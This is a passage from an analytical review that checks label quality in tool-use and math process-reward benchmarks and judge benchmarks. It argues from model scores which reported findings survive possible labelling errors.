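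Li and colleagues checked the labels in ToolPRMBench by having GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku vote on whether the action labeled correct in each pair was strictly better than the one labeled wrong. They kept pairs with three yes votes, discarded pairs with three no votes, and had people check some of the pairs with split votes. On a random sample of 100 pairs, people agreed with the filter's results 96% of the time.

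Yet GPT-5, tested as a judge, chose the labelled action in only 44.1% of the BFCL pairs (49 of 111), and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 45.9%. ToolPRM-GRPO, a small judge that Li and colleagues trained partly on other BFCL pairs, scored 86.4%.

Ordinary label noise can't explain GPT-5's score of 44.1% on BFCL. GPT-5 averages 84.5% on the other three subsets. If it were equally good on BFCL, then by the formula about 59% of the BFCL labels would have to be wrong to produce that score. A random sample of 100 pairs from the whole benchmark would contain about 36 from BFCL, and around 21 of those would be wrong, but people disagreed with the filter on only four pairs.

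If every pair needed at least two yes votes from the three filtering models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also can't have judged the pairs the same way both times. With consistent judgments, the three models would have preferred the labelled action in at least 67% of cases on average. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred it in 44.1% and 45.9% of cases, so the average would be only 63% even if Gemini 3 Flash had preferred it every time. People may have kept some pairs with fewer yes votes, but pairs with three yes votes would have raised the average.

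One possible cause is a mistake after filtering that swapped the correct and wrong actions in some pairs. The check of 100 pairs might not have caught this, and a judge trained on pairs with the same fault could learn to reproduce it. But the fault can't be that every pair is reversed, because GPT-5 would then have a true score of 55.9%, well below the 69.9% of the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

The labels may instead be right, and the models may have had less information during the test than during filtering. If the filtering prompt included a reference solution, which the test prompt lacks, the models could have recognised correct actions that they later failed to choose. In the file-copying example, the copy command looks reasonable to anyone who overlooks the tool's restriction. ToolPRM-GRPO may have learned such restrictions from its training pairs.

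The way Li and colleagues made the pairs could also affect the scores, since the wrong action comes from an agent and the correction from an annotating model. General models might prefer the agent's action because they would have made the same mistake, while a trained judge might learn to recognise the style of the corrections. But GPT-5 scored 83.7% on the ToolSandbox pairs, which were made the same way. Two other judges trained on the same pairs as ToolPRM-GRPO scored only 47.7% and 57.7% on BFCL, so any stylistic clue was not easy for every trained judge to learn.

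The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be. Having people relabel the 111 BFCL test pairs without seeing the existing labels would show whether the labels or the judges are wrong.

### Findings that survive the label errors

Labelling errors cannot explain how poorly early math-trained PRMs score on hard mathematics. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 82.4 on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, so no more than about 18% of the labels can be wrong unless o1-mini shares many of the experts' mistakes. Math-Shepherd scored 23.8 on the same solutions, and another 18 points would still leave it far behind o1-mini. Differences of two or three points between leading judges are much less reliable, because a few disputed labels could reverse them.

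The low detection rate for missing premises on PRMBench is also reliable. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed about three quarters of the wrong steps in that category, while volunteers rejected fewer than 8% of the samples they checked. The poor results on redundancy are less reliable because not everyone counts redundant steps as errors.

BFCL scores can't support any conclusion about transfer until someone explains them, but scores on the other ToolPRMBench subsets still can. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the filtering models, scored 90.1% on GTA, so at most about 10% of those labels are likely to be wrong. If 10% are, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 29.7% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 25%, which is further below chance and makes its preference for wrong actions look stronger.

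AgentRewardBench's finding that judges accept many failed attempts also stands, and the audit suggests the problem may be worse than the published scores indicate. The exact precision figures are less certain, because how the labellers treated a handful of borderline attempts could determine whether a judge falls just above or below 70%.

Label errors can't explain why some judges score lower on AgentProcessBench than always answering +1 would, since the same labels determine both scores. The highest scores are harder to interpret because they are close to human agreement with the labels. With thinking, Gemini-3-Flash matched the labels on 81.6% of steps, only about two points less than the people who relabelled trajectories without suggestions. A judge that scored 90% might be better than those people at recognising good steps, or only better at predicting the original annotators' labels.
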